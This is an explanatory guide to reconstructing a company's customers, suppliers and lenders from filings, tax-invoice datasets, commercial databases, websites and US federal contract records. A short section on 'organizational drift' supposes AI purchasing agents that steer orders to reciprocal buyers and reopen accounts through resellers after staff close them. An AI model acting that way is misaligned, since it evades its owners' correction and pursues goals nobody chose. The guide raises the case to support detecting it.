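# Mapping a firm's customers, suppliers and other counterparties from public records

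## What a counterparty network is and how much of it outsiders can see

A counterparty is any person or organization with which a firm trades, contracts, lends, borrows or invests. Most firms keep the full list private. Outsiders, meaning anyone without access to the firm's books, can still recover part of it from company filings, government contract databases, shipping records and statistical inference. Investors, journalists, investigators and economists do this for different reasons, but they all want to know whom the firm deals with and whether that has changed in a way that matters. Identifying counterparties is mostly patient work with records. Judging whether a change matters also takes some idea of how much a firm's counterparties normally change and what could have gone wrong.

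### Firms, links, direction and value

Researchers treat the dealings among firms as a network in which each firm is a node and each dealing between two firms is a link. In *Reconstructing supply networks*, a review of the field, Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues (2024) give each link a direction and a value equal to the worth of the goods and services that pass along it. A counterparty network is a little wider than their maps of trade because it also includes loans and investments.

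A small network might consist of a mill, a bakery, a café, a hotel and a bank. In one year the mill sells the bakery €200,000 of flour. The bakery sells €60,000 of bread to the café and €90,000 to the hotel. The bank lends the bakery €150,000, and the hotel rents the bakery a function room for €2,000. This network has five nodes and five links. Each link runs from the firm that provides the goods, service or loan to the firm that receives it, so the bakery has three incoming links and two outgoing ones. The bakery and the hotel have a link in each direction because each sells to the other. The café's only counterparty is the bakery. The café also depends on the mill's flour, but it never deals with the mill and may not know its name.

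The density of a network is the number of links E divided by the number of possible links, which is N(N − 1) for N firms. The five firms here could have 20 links, since each could supply the other four, and a quarter of those exist, so the density is 25%. Real economies have far lower densities. Astuti and Piras (2026), in *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, used the electronic invoices that the Italian tax office collected in 2019 to map 1,642,731 firms and 59,071,160 links, which gives a density of 0.0022%, or roughly one possible link in 46,000.

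Dividing links by firms gives an average of 36 suppliers and 36 customers per Italian firm in these records, since every link is one firm's sale and another firm's purchase. Individual firms vary enormously. *Firm-level production networks*, a 2026 comparison of the available datasets by Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, reports that in Ecuador and Hungary the firms with the most customers have tens of thousands of them, while the longest supplier lists are about a tenth as long. Because these hubs connect so many firms, two random firms in either country are only about three links apart, ignoring direction. A three-link path from a firm to a notorious smuggler is therefore not evidence of anything, since most firms have such a path.

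### Drift, and the two explanations that compete with it

People have long had reasons to watch a firm's partners, such as fraud and dependence on a fragile supplier. A newer reason is organizational drift, in which a firm that hands most of its decisions to AI comes to pursue goals that its owners, managers or overseers did not choose and cannot easily correct.

Suppose AI agents buy and sell for a wholesaler whose owners want profit. The agents begin to steer orders towards a few firms that buy back from them, so turnover rises but profit does not. Whenever staff close one of these accounts, the agents open another through a reseller. This would be drift, because the firm would be pursuing a goal that nobody chose and its staff could not easily correct it. Both conditions matter. A purchasing system that drops ten suppliers because management told it to cut costs has not drifted, even if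 the result is harsh. Nor has a system that places a foolish order that a manager cancels the next morning.

The case for looking at counterparties rests on the conjecture that an organization with a new goal will probably need some new partners, and that some of them will leave traces in records. Economists have tested the mapping methods thoroughly on trade, and investigators have used them to expose frauds, but there is no confirmed case of anyone using them to detect drift.

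Any change in a firm's partners has to be tested against three explanations: ordinary business change, human misconduct and drift. Ordinary change, such as a supplier closing, a customer merging or a product line ending, is common. *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (Reisch, Borsos and Thurner, 2025) found that 55% of Hungarian supply links in one year were gone the next. In misconduct, a person deliberately pursues a harmful goal. For example, a buyer takes kickbacks, or a ring of companies passes goods in a circle to avoid value-added tax (VAT). *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this VAT scheme costs European Union treasuries about €50 billion a year. If a manager uses AI agents to run such a scheme, it still counts as misconduct.

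All three can leave the same trace. For example, a trading company may appear between a manufacturer and a customer that used to buy direct. The customer may have moved its purchasing to a distributor. The manufacturer's sales director may secretly own the trading company and keep the margin. Or the manufacturer's AI agents may have picked the trading company for reasons no one approved, and no one can now undo the choice. These cases differ in who chose the change and whether anyone can reverse it, and a shipping record contains neither fact. Ordinary change is common and needs no hidden motive, so it makes sense to start with that explanation and drop it only where the records fit it badly.

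### How little is visible

Nobody has a map of the world's firms and their dealings. Pichler and colleagues estimate that there are more than 300 million firms and about 13 billion supply links. The Complexity Science Hub's *Understanding supply networks would have a significant impact* explains the number of links as an extrapolation from 300 million companies with an average of 40 domestic suppliers each, which gives roughly the published total. Bacilieri and colleagues put the number of firms at about 200 million, which would mean 8 billion links at 40 suppliers each. These totals are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

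Mungo and colleagues counted fewer than 3 million firms in the research datasets then available and concluded that research covered under 1% of the world's firms. The datasets that Bacilieri and colleagues list in 2026 add up to about 13 million firms, or about 4% of the world's 300 million, and the Italian invoices add another 1.6 million. The larger total somewhat overstates coverage, because nearly half of the 13 million come from Brazilian bank transfers over twelve years, and a transfer between two firms may be a loan or a subsidy rather than a purchase.

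An outsider gains little from the increase anyway, because tax offices and central banks hold most of these records. The best come from VAT, which sellers charge at each stage of production. Many tax offices collect VAT records that name both buyer and seller, and researchers have used these, by arrangement with the authorities, to map virtually all domestic trade between firms in Belgium, Ecuador, Hungary and about ten other places. Reisch and colleagues, who worked with data from the Hungarian central bank, describe such records as "highly protected", and Pichler and colleagues note that even policymakers usually cannot see the national maps.

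Commercially available records are much less complete. FactSet, a financial data company, compiles supply links from annual reports, investor presentations, websites, press releases and American shipping documents. Japan is a partial exception because credit-reporting companies there ask firms to name their main suppliers and customers. *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) reports that one of these companies, Tokyo Shoko Research, covers most Japanese firms above the very smallest.

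| Records | Year | Firms | Links | Links per firm | Holder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, invoices | 2019 | 1,642,731 | 59,071,160 | 36.0 | Tax office | Astuti and Piras |
| Hungary, VAT | 2021 | 493,616 | 18,710,235 | 37.9 | Tax office | Bacilieri and colleagues |
| Ecuador, VAT | 2015 | 86,345 | 3,372,929 | 39.1 | Tax office | Bacilieri and colleagues |
| Belgium, VAT | 2014 | 321,824 | 8,900,000 | 27.7 | Public authorities | Bacilieri and colleagues |
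| Japan, credit reports | 2020 | 1,520,605 | 5,860,726 | 3.9 | Private company | *Beyond Firms and Industries* |
| World, FactSet | 2021 | 220,508 | 535,187 | 2.4 | Private company | Bacilieri and colleagues |

FactSet covers about 0.07% of 300 million firms and 0.004% of 13 billion links. Adding the Japanese records brings the share of firms to about 0.6%, so "under 1%" is still a fair description of the two commercial sources' coverage. These sources show two suppliers per firm, compared with 38 in Hungary, because they miss nearly all the rest. They also make firms look more remote from one another than they are, with an average distance of about six links in FactSet and three in the complete tax records. They rarely give the value of a link.

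Their coverage does lean towards the largest firms. In the working paper that preceded their comparison, Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2023) calculated that FactSet's firms account for 43% of gross output in the United States and 29% worldwide. These figures measure the size of the firms, not the share of dealings that FactSet records. An outsider studying a large listed company starts with much more information than one studying a private manufacturer.

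Some of what the databases lack is publicly available. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, inferred 3,407 supply links from company websites. About 78% were absent from S&P Capital IQ, a widely used commercial database. Some of those inferences may be wrong, so the true gap could be smaller. Capital IQ also had thousands of links that the websites did not yield, so neither source could replace the other.

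Even complete tax records miss some counterparties. VAT data cover only domestic trade, so they omit foreign suppliers and customers. The Italian network leaves out sole traders, public bodies and consumers, and the remaining transactions make up 62% of the invoiced value.

Recorded networks can also grow or shrink because of how the data are collected, even when firms trade as before. In 2015 Hungarian firms had to report only their larger dealings, and the tax data held 356,788 links. By 2021 the threshold had effectively gone and the data held 18.7 million links, more than fifty times as many, which is far too large an increase to come from new trading relationships alone. FactSet's coverage fell from 220,508 firms in 2021 to 180,003 in 2022 because of problems in recording the data. An analyst who mistook either change for a change in business would already be wrong before considering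 any of the three explanations.

### The order of work, and an invented firm

An analyst first collects links from filings, websites, databases, contracts and shipping records, then decides which names refer to the same organization, and then estimates what no record shows. Next, the analyst sets a baseline for normal turnover, which is needed before testing for new intermediaries (parties placed between the original seller and the final buyer), circular deals, fictitious partners and dealings with AI-run businesses. Asking about drift makes sense only after those tests.

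Suppose a hypothetical firm, Company A, makes industrial sensors, and an outsider who searches public and commercial records can name 40 of its counterparties. A year later, the same search no longer finds 14 of them but finds 18 new ones. That leaves 26 of the original names and a visible total of 44. Five of the new names are trading companies under two years old. Two are openly run by AI agents, meaning that AI makes their routine commercial decisions, whoever legally owns them.

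The list of 40 names is surely incomplete. If Company A resembled the average Italian firm, it would have 36 domestic suppliers and 36 domestic customers, not counting lenders or anyone abroad. So some of the 14 missing partners may still be trading with it without appearing in public records, and some of the 18 newcomers may be old partners that have only now appeared in one. The young trading companies could be distributors, fronts for a dishonest manager, or companies chosen by unsupervised purchasing software. The two AI-run businesses may be good suppliers, but they deserve a separate look, mainly because if Company A also buys through AI agents, a deal could go through without a person on either side having considered it.

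## Finding customers and suppliers in filings, websites and commercial databases

A large customer of a listed company is usually the easiest counterparty to find, because accounting rules require the company to report how much it depends on that customer. The same rules let the company leave out the customer's name, so much of the work with filings is working out who the customer is.

### The 10% rule

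A public company in the United States that earns 10% or more of its revenue from one customer must report that fact, the amount, and which of its business segments made the sales. It does not have to name the customer. Firms under common control count as one customer, so sales to five subsidiaries of the same carmaker are added together.

Suppose Company A, the sensor maker, is listed and has revenue of $400 million. It sells $50 million of sensors to a carmaker, $44 million to a distributor and $36 million to a hospital group. The carmaker (12.5% of revenue) and the distributor (11%) appear in the annual report, perhaps only as "Customer 1" and "Customer 2", but the hospital group (9%) does not. The next year, Company A's revenue rises to $600 million while these three customers' purchases stay the same. The carmaker now accounts for 8.3% of revenue and the distributor for 7.3%, so neither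 has to appear, and an outsider comparing the two reports would see both disappear.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, introduced the threshold in 1976 in SFAS 14. It kept the threshold in SFAS 131, which replaced SFAS 14 for fiscal years beginning after December 15, 1997. The rule is now in ASC 280, the segment reporting section of the board's codified standards. A later amendment, ASU 2023-07, requires companies to report more about each segment's expenses but doesn't change the customer rule. IFRS 8, the equivalent in the international standards that most other countries use, has the same threshold and also lets a company withhold the customer's name.

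Regulation S-K, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, governs the descriptive parts of a filing. Item 101 of the regulation used to require a company to name a customer that brought in at least 10% of consolidated revenue if losing it would do the company material harm. Goodwin's *Text of Amendments to Regulation S-K Items 101, 103 and 105*, a law firm's marked-up copy of the rule, shows that requirement struck out. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) replaced it, from November 9, 2020, with a list of topics, including dependence on key customers, that a company should discuss if they are material to understanding its business. The SEC said that it still considered such dependence generally material to investors, so a company that depends on one buyer would find it hard to avoid the subject. But Item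 101 no longer expressly requires the company to name the buyer, and Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100*, a copy of the current text, still has the 2020 wording. If a customer's name disappeared from a company's reports around 2021, the rule change may be the reason.

Filings may soon contain less information. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes to let every company below the top size class use the lighter disclosure now meant for smaller and newer ones. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, notes that lighter disclosure would become the default for about 81% of the domestic companies that the SEC analyzed. Those companies could omit risk factors, where many companies disclose that they depend on one customer, from their periodic reports. A separate proposal, described in Newsfile's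 *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, giving outsiders fewer dates on which to check whether a link still existed.

### Working from both ends

A deal can matter much more to one firm than to the other, so it may appear in only one firm's filings. Suppose a listed chipmaker with revenue of $40 million sells $8 million of chips to Company A. The sale is 20% of the chipmaker's revenue, so the chipmaker has to report it and may well name Company A. Company A's filing does not mention the chipmaker, because the chips are under 3% of the $300 million it spends on supplies each year, and the 10% rule does not cover suppliers anyway.

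An analyst therefore reads Company A's own filings first, which tends to reveal its large customers, and then searches other companies' filings for Company A's name, which tends to reveal its small suppliers. Neither search turns up small customers or large suppliers.

Contracts fill part of that gap. Regulation S-K requires companies to file supply contracts that are material to their purchases or sales, so either side may have to file. Boyarchenko and Costello (2014), in *Counterparty Risk in Material Supply Contracts*, searched SEC filings for exhibits with "supply" or "procurement" in the title and a buyer and seller in the first paragraph. They ended up with only 427 pairs of listed firms between 1994 and 2013, but the contracts name the other party and set out terms such as duration, payment and warranties. A company that terminates a material contract must also report this on Form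 8-K, which gives the analyst an end date for the arrangement that few other public records provide.

When a company lists a customer only as "Customer 1", the customer's share of revenue can help identify it. If Customer 1 accounts for 12.5% of Company A's $400 million annual revenue, it must be able to spend $50 million a year on sensors, which rules out most candidates.

### Whether the reported links are real

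Cohen and Frazzini (2008), in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, used these disclosures to map listed American suppliers to their main customers, then tested whether the links predicted stock returns. They took the customers' names for 1980 to 2004 from Compustat, a financial database. (They attribute the duty to name customers to SFAS 131, but it came from Regulation S-K.) Many of the older names were abbreviations, so they used software to find names that sounded alike, checked the candidates by hand, and excluded any customer they could not match to exactly one listed company. This left 11,484 supplier-customer pairs. The average customer accounted for 20% of the supplier's sales, and the average supplier had 1.6 customers in the data.

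Cohen and Frazzini's opening example is Coastcast, a maker of golf club heads that in 2001 made half its sales to Callaway Golf. On June 8 of that year, Callaway cut its forecast of second-quarter revenue from $300 million to $250 million, and its shares closed 30% below their level of two days before. Coastcast's shares did not move. Analysts did not change their forecasts for Coastcast, and Cohen and Frazzini found no news story about it in the following two months. On July 19, Coastcast reported a loss of 4 cents a share. Its share price eventually fell, and an investor who had bet against it in June would have made 20% in two months.

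To see whether this was typical, Cohen and Frazzini ranked suppliers each month by their customers' share returns the month before. They simulated buying the fifth with the best-performing customers and selling short the fifth with the worst. From 1981 to 2004, the strategy would have earned about 1.55% a month beyond what standard risk factors would explain, and 1.24% after their fullest set of adjustments. On average, a supplier's share price made about 60% of its eventual move in the same month as the customer's and the rest over the next six months.

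A less famous test in the same paper is more useful for mapping counterparties than the slow reaction, which is mainly a finding about investors' attention. Cohen and Frazzini compared the same pairs of firms in years with and without a reported link, and found that the two firms' sales and operating income moved together more closely in the linked years. Being in related industries would not explain the difference, since the firms were in those industries in the other years too. The disclosures therefore seem to track real dealings in aggregate, at least large ones, but the test cannot confirm the link between any single pair.

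Later studies support the links more firmly than the original explanation of the returns. Boyarchenko and Costello found similar predictability between firms with supply contracts, but none between the same firms before the contract began. They also cite studies that found the pattern between whole industries and in other developed markets. But Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* that Ali and Hirshleifer (2020) showed that shared analyst coverage accounts for many of these effects. When the same analysts follow two firms, each firm's returns help predict the other's. If that is right, much of the pattern is not specific to trade, and one share price moving after another is poor evidence that the two firms do business with each other.

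### Names that firms leave out

Ellis, Fee and Thomas (2012) concluded that competition is an important reason companies disclose less about their large customers, since naming a customer can help rivals. Chen, Tian and Yu (2022) found that suppliers also redact more when their major customers have proprietary information to protect. So a missing name is usually an ordinary commercial choice and weak evidence of fraud. A map made from filings is therefore likely to have the most gaps in industries where trade secrets matter most, which may well include sensors.

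Language models can recover some of the names. Yang and Zhang had AI agents read the latest annual reports of 42 companies in the Nasdaq-100 share index, copy out the words that described each relationship, and infer the other party where the filing did not name it but the context allowed a guess. The agents produced 547 records. The filing named the other party in 234, and the agents inferred it in 148. Another 155 gave only a category, such as "uranium suppliers". The remaining ten came from filings that the agents failed to retrieve properly.

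Micron, a maker of memory chips, had reported that an unnamed customer brought in 17% of its revenue. The agents inferred that the customer was Nvidia, and a later disclosure confirmed it. Not every inference will be correct, so a dataset should label inferred names separately from stated ones, as this one does.

Yang and Zhang then combined these records with the votes of other agents that read no documents and relied on general knowledge, producing a network of 149 links among the 42 firms. A separate AI auditor with web access tried to refute 30 of the links. It confirmed 23, judged four plausible and refuted three, all of them among the links with the lowest weights. However, the method also links competitors and firms that share a supplier, so many links do not represent dealings between the two firms. One of the strongest joins Cadence and Synopsys, which are rivals in chip-design software.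 Only the supplier, customer and similar records are useful for a counterparty map. The general-knowledge agents are also unsafe for historical work, because the training data of a 2026 model may include deals that nobody could have known about in 2021.

### Commercial databases and company websites

FactSet, Bloomberg and S&P sell ready-made maps of these relationships. S&P Capital IQ covers 580,000 firms and about 2 million relationships, including 930,000 supply links and 580,000 credit links. The credit links are useful because lenders are counterparties too, and the 10% rule does not cover them. But 930,000 supply links is only 1.6 per firm, even fewer than in FactSet. These databases also draw largely on the same public disclosures, so a link that appears in two of them may come from the same sentence in one filing, in which case it should count as one piece of evidence.

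Company websites are a more independent source. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, a study led by Şeyda Köse, used them to identify relationships between semiconductor firms. The researchers started with 21,245 firms, of which 8,538 had their own website, and collected 170 million archived pages from 2015 to 2025 from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They kept pages that linked to another firm on the list, dropped firms that appeared in the archive only occasionally, and searched the rest for words such as "supply", "purchase" and "partner", which left about 200,000 pages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each page and assigned the two firms' relationship to one of six categories: supply in either direction, ownership in either direction, partnership, or unclear. This step cost about $130.

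People labeled 100 of the pages by hand to check the model. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* reports that 88.4% of the pages the model flagged as describing a relationship did describe one (its precision), and that the model flagged 70.4% of the pages that did (its recall). An earlier system that read American filings had a precision of about 83% but a recall below 20%.

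That recall figure covers only relationships that a page describes, and most firms never mention most of their suppliers online. It may also be too high, because the researchers balanced the sample to keep pages with no identified relationship from dominating it, and those are the pages where missed relationships would be.

The comparison with Capital IQ gives a better idea of how much is missing. It covers supply links among 493 firms that appear in both sources:

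| Supply links among the 493 shared firms | Number |
|---|---|
| In S&P Capital IQ | 3,031 |
| From company websites | 1,692 |
| In both | 380 |
| Expected in both by chance | about 165 |

The 380 shared links are 22% of the website links and 13% of Capital IQ's. A nearly complete source would contain nearly all the correct links in the other, so neither source is nearly complete.

The hand-labeled pages are evidence against another explanation for the low overlap, that most of the website links were wrong. The overlap is also 2.3 times the level expected by chance, which the researchers calculated by shuffling who was linked to whom while keeping each firm's number of links fixed. It exceeds chance among obscure firms as well as famous ones, so the two sources do seem to cover the same network. Some of the gap between them may come from failures to match names.

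A method used to estimate wildlife populations gives a rough total for the links among these firms. Capital IQ contains 22% of the links that websites revealed. If it also contains 22% of all the links, its 3,031 links imply a total of about 13,500, and the two sources together would hold about a third of them. False links from websites inflate this estimate, while the tendency of both sources to pick up well-known dealings lowers it. Both sources also accumulate links over a decade or more, so many of the 13,500 would never have existed at the same time.

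Websites rarely give the value of a transaction, and a page can still list a customer long after the customer has left, so they are better evidence that a link existed than of when it ended. Web archives can also miss whole firms. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips and is central to the industry, was absent from the web archive for technical reasons. The researchers noticed and collected its press releases separately, but they would probably have missed the absence of a small firm they weren't looking for.

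### Which source to use for which firm

Research on a listed American company starts with its annual report and contract exhibits, then moves to other companies' filings. A commercial database can then add what those searches missed and saves a good deal of time on name matching. The company's website is worth reading even when a database covers the firm well.

A private company usually files nothing with the SEC, so an outsider depends on what its partners publish. A listed supplier may name it as a major customer, a listed buyer may file a contract with it, and distributors often name their suppliers online. If a commercial database shows no suppliers for a private firm, that is almost no evidence that the firm has none.

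Foreign companies listed in the United States generally describe their business on Form 20-F, which has its own requirements in place of Item 101. Accounts prepared under IFRS 8 give the size of the largest customers but often not their names, though a search of American suppliers' filings may supply one or two of the names. Websites can be used to trace foreign companies too, but a single address such as samsung.com can stand for subsidiaries in dozens of countries. A link found there identifies only the group, so the analyst still has to find out which company signed the contract.

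If Company A were private, most of its 40 known counterparties would have come from records that other firms keep.

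## Tracing government contracts and subcontracts

U.S. federal agencies publish records of much of what they buy, so a private firm that files nothing with the SEC may still have a detailed public record as a government contractor. That record is good evidence of what the firm sells to the government, but it contains much less about the firm's own suppliers, which appear only if the firm reports them as subcontractors.

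### How a contract becomes a public record

A contracting officer, the official with authority to commit an agency's money, signs the contract and completes a report on it, normally within three business days. The report lists the seller, the agency, the date, the amount and the type of product. The agency's software sends the report to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), a database run by the General Services Administration (GSA). Each later change to the contract, called a modification, gets its own report. The public can read the data on SAM.gov, GSA's site for firms that do business with the government, or on USAspending.gov, a Treasury site that also covers grants and loans.

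Agencies reported about $755 billion in contract spending to FPDS in fiscal year 2024, according to *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. SAM.gov holds more than 110 million contract records, according to Technology Transformation Services (2026), a unit of GSA.

Many guides to these records are out of date because GSA has been moving older sites into SAM.gov. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) names SAM.gov as the authoritative place to search for contracts and directs people who don't want an account to USAspending. *Subaward Reporting in SAM.gov* and *Subcontracting Plan Reporting in SAM* cover the move of the subcontract sites. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), last updated in August, scheduled the old bulk data feed to close before the fiscal year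 ended on September 30.

| System | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FPDS database | Receives agencies' contract reports | Live; GSA expects to retire it in fiscal year 2029 |
| FPDS search page (ezSearch) | Public search | Closed February 24, 2026; now in SAM.gov |
| FPDS ATOM feed | Bulk data | Due to close by September 30, 2026; SAM.gov has a replacement |
| FSRS | Reports of individual subcontracts and grant subawards | Closed March 8, 2025; now in SAM.gov |
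| eSRS | Reports on small-business subcontracting plans | Closed February 2026; now in SAM.gov |
| SAM.gov | Contract and subcontract search, firm registration | Live; contract search needs a free account |
| USAspending.gov | Contracts, grants, loans and other spending | Live; no account needed |

GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* directs users to two other tools for NASA-specific awards, which have not moved to the new search. The replacement for the bulk feed adds a way to retrieve contract records that agencies deleted in the past six months. If a contract disappears between two searches, this can show whether an agency deleted the record.

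### Palantir's record, and three amounts that are easy to confuse

Palantir, a data software company, sells to the government under more than one name. Every registered contractor has a 12-character unique entity identifier. The parent, Palantir Technologies Inc., has FSY4LVSBGWB7, and Palantir USG, the subsidiary that holds many of the federal contracts, has HNN4F9JZWDY8. Contractology's *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a page built from federal data, lists $276.0 million for the parent and $744.5 million for the subsidiary, so a search for the parent's identifier alone would miss 73% of the combined total. The contract data also include the ultimate parent's name and identifier, which help to group the two before matching them to other registers.

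One of Palantir USG's orders came from the State Department's financial services bureau in September 2025. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, shows three amounts for it:

- **$3.2 million obligated.** An obligation is a legally binding commitment to spend money now or later, in the USAspending definition that POGO, a watchdog group, uses.
- **$9.6 million current value.** This is the value of the work ordered so far, including any options the agency has taken up.
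- **$48.6 million potential value.** The order would reach this amount if the agency took up every option through September 2030.

Payments, or outlays, are separate from these amounts and usually come later. A 2014 law added them to the public reporting of federal awards, according to *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate. For a counterparty map, obligations are usually the best measure of a link's value, because they record what the agency has committed to the seller so far. Using the potential value would make this link look 15 times as large.

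The gap between the ceiling and the amount obligated can be far wider for umbrella agreements, under which agencies place individual orders. In July 2025 the Army signed one with Palantir that had a ceiling of $10 billion. HigherGov shows $13.8 million obligated under it, about 0.14% of the ceiling. That total is out of date, since a USAspending record republished by Voidly shows a single later order under the same agreement with $45.2 million obligated. Anyone using a republished record should check its date and look up the official version.

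### Turning records into links

Each order gives a link from the seller to the agency:

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir USG | State Department, financial services bureau | September 30, 2025 | $3.2 million |
| Palantir USG | Defense Department, order W911NF25FA022 | September 22, 2025 | $2.6 million |
| Palantir USG | Army, order W519TC26F0042 | February 9, 2026 | $45.2 million |

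The table leaves out the umbrella agreements because their totals already include the orders. For example, the State Department order belongs to an agreement with $35.4 million obligated and a $410 million ceiling, so adding the agreement's total would count the order's $3.2 million twice. An order's award key on USAspending identifies its umbrella agreement. The key for the Army order, `CONT_AWD_W519TC26F0042_9700_W519TC25D0039_9700`, contains the order number and then the agreement number, each followed by the Defense Department's code, 9700.

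Modifications then change the contract's value. ProPublica's page on an earlier Palantir contract, *Palantir Platform Pilot Evaluation Term License COVID-19*, explains that a $0 action usually changes something other than the amount, and a negative one generally means that the agency adjusted or canceled the contract. Suppose an agency obligates $500,000 to Company A in March, adds $200,000 in June, records a change of address at $0 in July and takes back $150,000 in December. The net obligation for the year is $550,000. The December entry may only release money that the work didn't need, so it is weak evidence that the relationship has ended.

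A modification can also raise the potential value without committing more money. The potential value of another Palantir order, for a data platform, rose from $217.8 million to $358.5 million after the initial award. An analyst who tracked potential values would record the relationship as 65% larger, regardless of how much money the agency had committed.

Some apparent changes in partners are only changes in paperwork. The Army agreement took over existing contracts in which Palantir had been the main contractor or a subcontractor. Where it had been a subcontractor, the old records would have linked it to another company, while the new ones link it directly to the Army. An outsider comparing the two years could see a partner disappear even if Palantir kept supplying the same software to the same users.

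Announcements are also less reliable than the contract record. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up in 2025, reported $1.7 billion in savings on a Defense Health Agency contract for IT services. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that officials had marked the contract for termination but never ended it or cut its scope, value or funding. An analyst who relied on the announcement would have removed a customer relationship that still existed.

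### Subcontracts, and why the chain stops

*52.204-10 Reporting Executive Compensation and First-Tier Subcontract Awards* (2020), a clause in most government contracts above a minimum size, sets the rules for reporting subcontracts. The prime contractor, the firm that deals directly with the agency, must report its subcontracts by the end of the month after it signs them. Each report includes the subcontractor's name, identifier, parent company and address, along with the amount, the date, the work and the prime contract number. Researchers can use these reports to link two private firms with a date and a value, which few other public records allow.

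The threshold for reporting a subcontract rose from $30,000 to $40,000 on October 1, 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The threshold for states passing on federal grants is still $30,000, according to GAO's *Grants Management* (November 2026). A prime contractor with gross income under $300,000 in the previous tax year doesn't have to report subcontracts, and no prime contractor has to report a subcontractor below that income.

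The reporting duty covers only first-tier subcontracts, which are those the prime contractor awards itself. Suppose the Army pays an engineering firm $20 million for a surveillance system. The firm buys $3 million of sensors for the system from Company A, which buys $500,000 of chips to make them. The Army's record shows the engineering firm, and the firm's subcontract report should show Company A. No one has to report the chipmaker, even though its sale is more than ten times the reporting threshold, because Company A is not the prime contractor.

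The reports are also poor evidence of when a relationship ended. A contractor reports a subcontract when signing it, updates the report only if a detail changes, and files nothing further after the subcontract expires. A lack of updates can therefore mean that work is continuing as planned or that it finished a year ago.

### What auditors found

GAO's 2025 audit of contract data found that 34 of the 70 agencies that reported to FPDS in fiscal year 2023 did not confirm that they had completed their annual data quality report, but these agencies accounted for only 0.26% of the contract spending. A missing report also doesn't show that an agency's contract records are wrong.

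The evidence on subawards (subcontracts and grant money that a recipient passes on) is much worse. GAO estimated that about 70% of the larger, second-phase awards in two federal research programs for small businesses involved at least one subcontractor or consultant. Arkin reports that only 10% of the awards GAO reviewed had any subaward information on USAspending. The site would therefore show a partner for at most about one in seven of the awards that had one. Some of the missing partners may have fallen below the reporting threshold, so the figure does not measure how many firms broke the rules.

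Defense contracts have a similar problem. The DoD inspector general's 2022 *Audit of Department of Defense Small Business Subcontracting Requirements* found that prime contractors had not complied with the subcontract reporting rules on 34 contracts, worth $497.9 million. The sample contained 49 contracts, according to *DoD IG small business subcontracting audit findings*, a summary by the accounting firm CohnReznick, so about 69% were noncompliant. That rate may not hold for defense contracts in general, because the audit examined small-business rules.

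Grant records also contain many duplicates. GAO (2023) judged that roughly 26% of reported grant subawards unrelated to COVID-19, and about 11% of those related to it, were likely duplicates. One subaward had a recorded value of $1 quintillion, around 30,000 times the annual output of the American economy, and five others exceeded that annual output. Contractors reported subcontracts through the same website, so similar mistakes are plausible there, but the duplicate rate could be higher or lower.

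Omissions harm a map more than duplicates or wrong values do, because an analyst can't recover an unreported subcontract by cleaning the data. If a prime contractor reports the same $300,000 subcontract with Company A twice, under the same number and date, the analyst can delete one copy and keep the link. If a subcontract's reported value exceeds that of the whole prime contract, the analyst can keep the link and mark the value as unknown.

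A missing subaward report is also weak evidence of concealment. HUD OIG, the inspector general of the federal housing department, found that grant recipients did not know the reporting rules because the department had given them too little guidance. GAO's November 2026 review of state audits again found that some subaward reports were inaccurate or had never been filed.

### Purchases that are missing or late

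SAM.gov's contract search covers only unclassified contracts, so a firm that does mostly classified work can look much less dependent on the government than it is. Public records of ordinary Defense Department contracts also appear after a 90-day delay, so an analyst comparing the final quarters of two years should wait until at least the April after the second year.

Agencies can make small purchases, often with a government payment card, without reporting each one. The limit for most of these "micro-purchases" rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. According to the Federal Register notice of the change, an estimated 49,000 awards a year had fallen between the two limits. FPDS also contained about 562,000 awards a year at or below $10,000, so agencies do report many small purchases. Still, if Company A sells a federal laboratory $12,000 of sensors every year, the 2026 sale could be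 missing from the records even though it took place.

USAspending also omits some "other transaction agreements", flexible deals that are exempt from some purchasing laws. Arkin identified $77.5 billion of these that the Defense Department had reported in SAM.gov for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 but that did not appear on USAspending. An analyst studying a defense technology firm therefore needs to search both sites. In fiscal year 2022, 49 of the 152 agencies in the government's consolidated accounts did not report to USAspending at all, though many of them may not have had to.

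### When a reseller is the only name on the contract

Agencies buy much of their commercial software from resellers rather than directly from developers. Suppose an agency pays a reseller $1.2 million for an AI writing assistant. The contract record names the reseller as the seller and the reseller's owner as the parent company. It has no separate field for the developer. The developer's name may appear in the purchase description, but that description may just read "software licenses".

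A subcontract report may not name the developer. The reporting clause excludes a contractor's general agreements with its vendors, such as long-term supply arrangements that serve several contracts. A reseller's standing agreement with a developer may well fall under that exclusion, in which case the reseller does not have to name the developer. A developer may also sell access to its AI model through a cloud company whose services the reseller then sells. If the reseller did report its supplier, the report would still omit the developer, because it would name only the cloud company.

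The description is often the best remaining clue, but GSA's new data interface, unlike the old feed, cannot filter by it. An analyst can still search by keyword on SAM.gov, or download the records and search their descriptions. If the agency published a justification for buying a particular brand, that document should name the product. A reseller's website may list the brands it carries, which narrows the candidates but does not show what any one agency bought.

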